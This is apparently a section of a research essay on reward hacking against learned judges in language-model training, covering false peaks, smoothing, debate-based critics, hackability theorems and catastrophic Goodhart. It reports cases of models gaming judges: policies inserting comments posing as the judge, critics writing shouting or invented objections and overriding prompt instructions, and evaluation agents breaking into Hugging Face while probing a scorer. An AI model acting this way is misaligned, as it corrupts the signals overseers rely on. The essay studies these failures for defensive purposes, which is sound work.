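Another model may often reach a false peak that the search policy rarely reaches. Suppose the search policy writes an exploit once in 10 million responses. A search of 100,000 responses then has a 1% chance of producing it at least once. A stronger policy that writes it a hundred times as often has a 63% chance of producing it in the same number of responses, and may then learn to repeat it.

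In these experiments, the search policies and the policies trained afterwards started from models of the same size, usually the same model. An 8-billion-parameter search policy found serious flaws in a 340-billion-parameter judge, but none of the experiments tested whether a small search policy finds the flaws a larger policy would.

Even an equally strong policy may exploit different faults. When Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for three times the optimal time, only 1.3% of its responses to test prompts met their strict definition of a successful attack. Most of the responses were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. Because the search looks for responses that the second judge scores very low, it may miss the milder faults that ordinary training reinforces.

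Auditors can also be less effective against types of exploit they weren't trained on. An auditor trained only on flattery reduced the gaming of coding tests from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on coding reduced it to 19.6%. Protection carried over well between flattery and excessive length. A search therefore needs examples of each broad type of exploit, but doesn't have to cover every exploit separately.

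Designers can close the gap in strength by retraining the judge against the policy throughout training. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes this setup for grant abstracts, with a 32-billion-parameter policy and a 235-billion-parameter judge. At each update, the judge is also trained on 512 older responses from the policy's last 500 batches, paired with reference abstracts, which should help it still recognize earlier exploits. The score scale shifts whenever the judge changes, so a rising score no longer means that the policy has improved, even by the judge's standard. No program can check an abstract's quality either, so the developers save the abstracts from every evaluation for outside judges to assess.

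## Broad false peaks and the costs of flattening

Searching for false peaks takes a lot of compute. Smoothing and gradient regularisation skip the search and instead assume that false peaks are narrower than true ones. If a judge's false peaks are broader than its true ones, both methods can make the policy worse.

### Flat but wrong

Ackermann and colleagues concede that gradient regularisation may favour flat but incorrect maxima, and that it could even cause reward hacking on a judge that has them. The length of the gradient would then be a misleading warning sign, because it could stay small while the policy settled on a false peak.

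Suppose the peaks from the earlier example swap widths, so that the true peak has height 1 and width 0.05, and the false peak has height 2 and width 1. The penalty weight is still 0.01. Two widths from the top of the true peak, the penalty makes the policy move away from the peak at 62% of the speed at which it would have climbed without the penalty. Two widths from the top of the false peak, the penalty slows the climb by only 0.8%.

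True peaks are likely to be narrow when only an exact answer will do, such as a number or a line of code. Maths is a task of this kind, yet gradient regularisation raised accuracy there. Ackermann and colleagues say they know of no judge with flat false peaks, though the flattery that Fein and colleagues measured looks like such a peak. Ackermann and colleagues' policies had at most 3 billion parameters, and a larger policy might find strategies that these could not carry out.

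### Tricks and general strategies

A hack can be a very particular output that happens to score well, much like overfitting, or a general strategy that works on many tasks. When it is a general strategy, the hack is the highest peak in the judge's reward landscape, and honest work is a lower peak where the policy stays only until training finds a way across. Reshaping may make the crossing harder, but a stronger policy with more possible actions has more routes to try. If the most capable models now hack mainly through general strategies, methods that remove narrow peaks will matter less and less.

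An incident in July 2026 lends this argument some support. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Trying to understand the scorer is a general strategy, but the incident is only indirect evidence about a learned judge's reward landscape.

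Google DeepMind's experiments with a prompted judge provide more direct evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on competition maths. The policy learned to insert comments posing as the judge or as a critic of its own solution. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed.

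Like the superfluous brackets in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, this exploit could work on nearly every problem and still be a narrow peak on each. Measuring the peak's width would require rewording the fake verdicts and checking whether the score stayed high. Smoothing over paraphrases might still remove such a peak if the rewriter kept only the mathematics, but a rewriter that preserved the whole meaning would keep the fake verdict.

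Several methods do not depend on how broad a false peak is. Caps and clustering depend on the peak's height, ensembles on whether all the judges share the peak, the latent-distance penalty on how unusual the response is, and retraining on whether the search finds the peak. Flattery could still get past most of these methods, because several judges may reward it and the original model may already flatter users, so flattering responses may not look unusual.

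### Adding a critic to a fixed judge

A broader objection to reshaping applies to every fixed judge, whatever the shape of its peaks. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit flaws unless designers add something to the process. In every setup they tried, a single policy trained directly on the judge's scores learned to hack the judge. All those setups used maths problems, so the hypothesis goes well beyond the evidence.

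The addition they tested is debate. Each round has four parts:

1. The policy writes a solution. It reasons first, but the judge does not see the reasoning.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a critic and argues against the solution.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. With six votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

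Training updates the shared model as both solver and critic, while the judge stays frozen. The judge's verdict on a given exchange therefore stays the same, but a given solution's score changes as the critic learns to attack it better. This can lower a false peak without retraining the judge. After training, developers use only the solver's first response.

The policy was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A program checked the answers, but the debate runs used its results only for measurement. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems held out from training.

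| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the program, a gain of only 2 points. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers. The judge's written assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before.

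Part of the difference could come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and did not collapse afterwards. If slower training were the only cause, accuracy should have started to decline during the remaining 60%, so the critic probably did protect the policy.

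The critic seems to need to keep learning. In preliminary experiments, debate with a frozen critic did about as well as the judge alone, or worse. This fits the hypothesis, since a frozen critic and a frozen judge together amount to another fixed judge. Showing the judge two solutions at once did not help either, and the policy hacked this setup faster than the ordinary one. Kenton and colleagues did not report a comparison with smoothing, gradient regularisation or ensembles, so it is unclear whether debate works better than those methods.

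A second experiment weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Hacking emerged faster, and debate with one critique worked less well than it had with the ordinary judge. When the solver could also answer the critique, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with one critique. The extra turn made no difference with the ordinary judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

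Debate also adds a second model, the critic, that can exploit the judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with limits, the critic used capital letters and bold type and demanded that the judge reject the solution. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction during training.

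Kenton and colleagues think debaters will hack the judge by default unless designers restrict them. They cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Both experiments used maths, where a critic can point to a definite error. In open-ended writing, a persuasive but false objection may be much harder for the judge to dismiss.

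### When a proxy cannot be hacked

The hypothesis about fixed judges has a partial mathematical counterpart. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and the true reward hackable if one policy has a higher average proxy score than another but a lower average true reward. Without such a pair of policies, raising the average proxy score can never lower the average true reward.

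One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 2. The proxy counts clean rooms. It is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any one, and all three are worth more than any two. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable. It scores the attic and bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen alone at 1, although their true values are 2.5 and 3. Similarly, grouping a judge's scores into levels is safe only as long as the small differences it ignores never add up to more than the differences it keeps.

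This robot has only eight possible policies, one for each choice of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies, meaning one that distinguishes between policies but does not rank them exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the proof fails if the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, all lie on a single line.

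The result is much less favourable for language models, which choose words at random with probabilities that training can change by tiny amounts. If the set of policies contains some policy and all its slight variations, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The problem remains even when we consider only the policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal.

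A small example shows how demanding this is. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 0, 1 and 3, and the judge ranks them correctly but scores them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always writes the second response has a quality of 1 and a score of 2. A policy that picks the first or third response with equal probability has an average quality and an average score of 1.5. The judge gives the first policy a higher score, although the second policy is better. Bending or rounding a perfect judge's scores can create the same problem, as Skalse and colleagues show for a step-shaped proxy and a bell-shaped true reward.

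But "hackable" has a weak meaning here. In the example, a policy that fully maximises the judge's score always writes the third response, which is also the best one. Under the definition, a judge is hackable if some change of policy could raise the score and lower the quality, however unlikely the change or small the loss of quality. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave limited optimisation to future work.

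The theorem does not strictly apply to a real language model either. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it cannot produce every slight variation of a policy. The result is a good reason not to expect any imperfect judge to be safe under every change of policy, but it does not prove that strong optimisation will end badly. The same reasoning applies to debate, because at any moment the judge and the current critic together form a proxy of the same kind.

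### Rare but enormous errors

The damage a judge's errors can do depends partly on how large the rare errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score $U$ as the sum of true quality $V$ and an error $X$, and ask whether a KL penalty can keep the policy safe. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

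The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,P(X>t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a>0.$$

If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an average proxy score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct one, Kwa and colleagues raise the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$ and leave the policy otherwise almost unchanged. The average score then rises by roughly $c$ or more, because a probability of $c/t$ multiplies scores of at least $t$. For large $t$, the KL divergence is approximately

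$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)},$$

where $P(U>t)$ is the original probability of such a score. The logarithm grows as $t$ rises, but with a heavy tail it grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression shrinks to zero.

Suppose the reference model exceeds a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and $c$ is 10. Scores above $t$ then average $1.5t$, so the gain is 15 rather than 10.

| Threshold $t$ | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
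|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | $10^{-21}$ | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 |

In the last row, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model and earns its extra reward from one response in a million. If true quality has a light tail, such a small KL divergence barely changes its average, so the proxy score can rise without limit while the policy gets no better. With a light-tailed score, where the probability of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same construction gives a gain of about 10, but its KL divergence is also about 10 whatever the threshold.

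The theorem guarantees that such policies exist but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, which could still improve true quality. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality under the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

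Their measurements suggest that current judges fall in the safe, light-tailed case. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open judge, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If the policy wrote the best of these 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the error is light-tailed.

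### What a limit on the score changes

An upper limit on each response's score rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 from the reference policy can score at most 0.1 higher on average.

The limit has to apply to each response's score, not to the average score. Suppose a policy scores 1,500 on 1% of its responses and 0 on the rest, while the reference model always scores 0. The policy's average score is 15, and a sigmoid of that average is almost 1, compared with 0.5 for the reference model. Applying the sigmoid to each response before averaging gives only 0.505. Kwa and colleagues argue that when designers bound only the average and add a KL penalty, policies close to the optimum gain almost no true quality, because near the bound, reducing the KL divergence improves the objective more than raising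 the score does.

Limiting the reward can also do harm when real value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would stop taking huge gains and losses into account if designers clipped its reward. This is probably less of a concern for a chatbot's answers, but it might matter for research, where a few results are worth far more than the rest.

Bounding a judge's scores does not prevent ordinary reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues' policies hacked a judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, and the DeepMind policy hacked one whose reward never exceeded 1. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation even though open judges seem to be light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because error and quality are not independent. For example, a judge may overrate features that make a response worse.

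The paper gives an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 where quality lies between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. Selecting only responses with extremely high scores then yields mostly mediocre responses with large errors, because excellent responses are much rarer. The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0, but it should be 1, because among the responses with large errors, the better ones need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold. With either limit, more selection stops improving quality, and capping the scores would not fix that.

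### Slower learning

Flattening a judge's scores can also remove the differences that the policy learns from. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad response with equal probability. If the judge scores them 1 and 0, the variance of the scores is 0.25. If it scores them 0.55 and 0.45, the ranking is the same, but the variance is 0.0025. This raises the lower bound on training time that Razin and colleagues proved by a factor of about 4.6. In this simple case, training actually slows tenfold, because the gradient shrinks in proportion to the gap between the two scores.

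A developer could undo that slowdown by multiplying the learning rate by ten, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by the spread of scores. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their judges on a common scale before comparing them. One judge ranked the responses as the gold judge did but gave them scores that were closer together, roughly as a careless reshaping method would. Its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the gold judge and 0.314 to 0.630 for five trained judges.

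This perfectly accurate judge raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the judges, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the data. Accuracy, averaged over the policy's own responses and those of other models, correlated at −0.40 with that gain. Only a handful of judges were compared, and the accuracy correlation is negative partly because one of them was built to be accurate but flat.

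Viswanathan and colleagues reply that only the variance between responses of unequal quality is useful. Suppose a policy writes four responses equally often, two correct and two wrong. The correct ones score 2 when plain and 6 when hedged, and the wrong ones score 0 and 4. The total variance is 5. The difference between correct and wrong responses, which average 4 and 2, accounts for only 1 of this, and the higher scores for hedging account for the other 4. If a designer scores both correct responses 4 and both wrong ones 2, the variance falls by 80%, but correct responses still score 2 points higher. Under GRPO, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses rises from 0.89 to 2.

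Razin and colleagues' results partly support this reply. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true quality better than variance alone, with a correlation of 0.94. In a second experiment, the published judge RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy score, but this did not lead to higher true quality because the judge was inaccurate. During the first two passes or so of the first experiment, however, one of the trained judges improved the policy faster than the gold judge. Exaggerating real differences can therefore help for a while, even when the judge also makes mistakes. In longer runs, gains in true quality levelled off sooner with the trained judges and could turn into losses.

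Designers cannot separate useful variance from harmful variance without knowing the true quality of the responses. Clustering only estimates the split, and a sigmoid is applied without any such estimate, so either may hide the difference between a good answer and an excellent one. On tasks where a program verifies the answers, a developer can check whether reshaping slows learning by comparing how quickly accuracy rises with and without it. On open-ended tasks, slow progress could mean either that reshaping has blocked a false peak or that it has flattened a true one.
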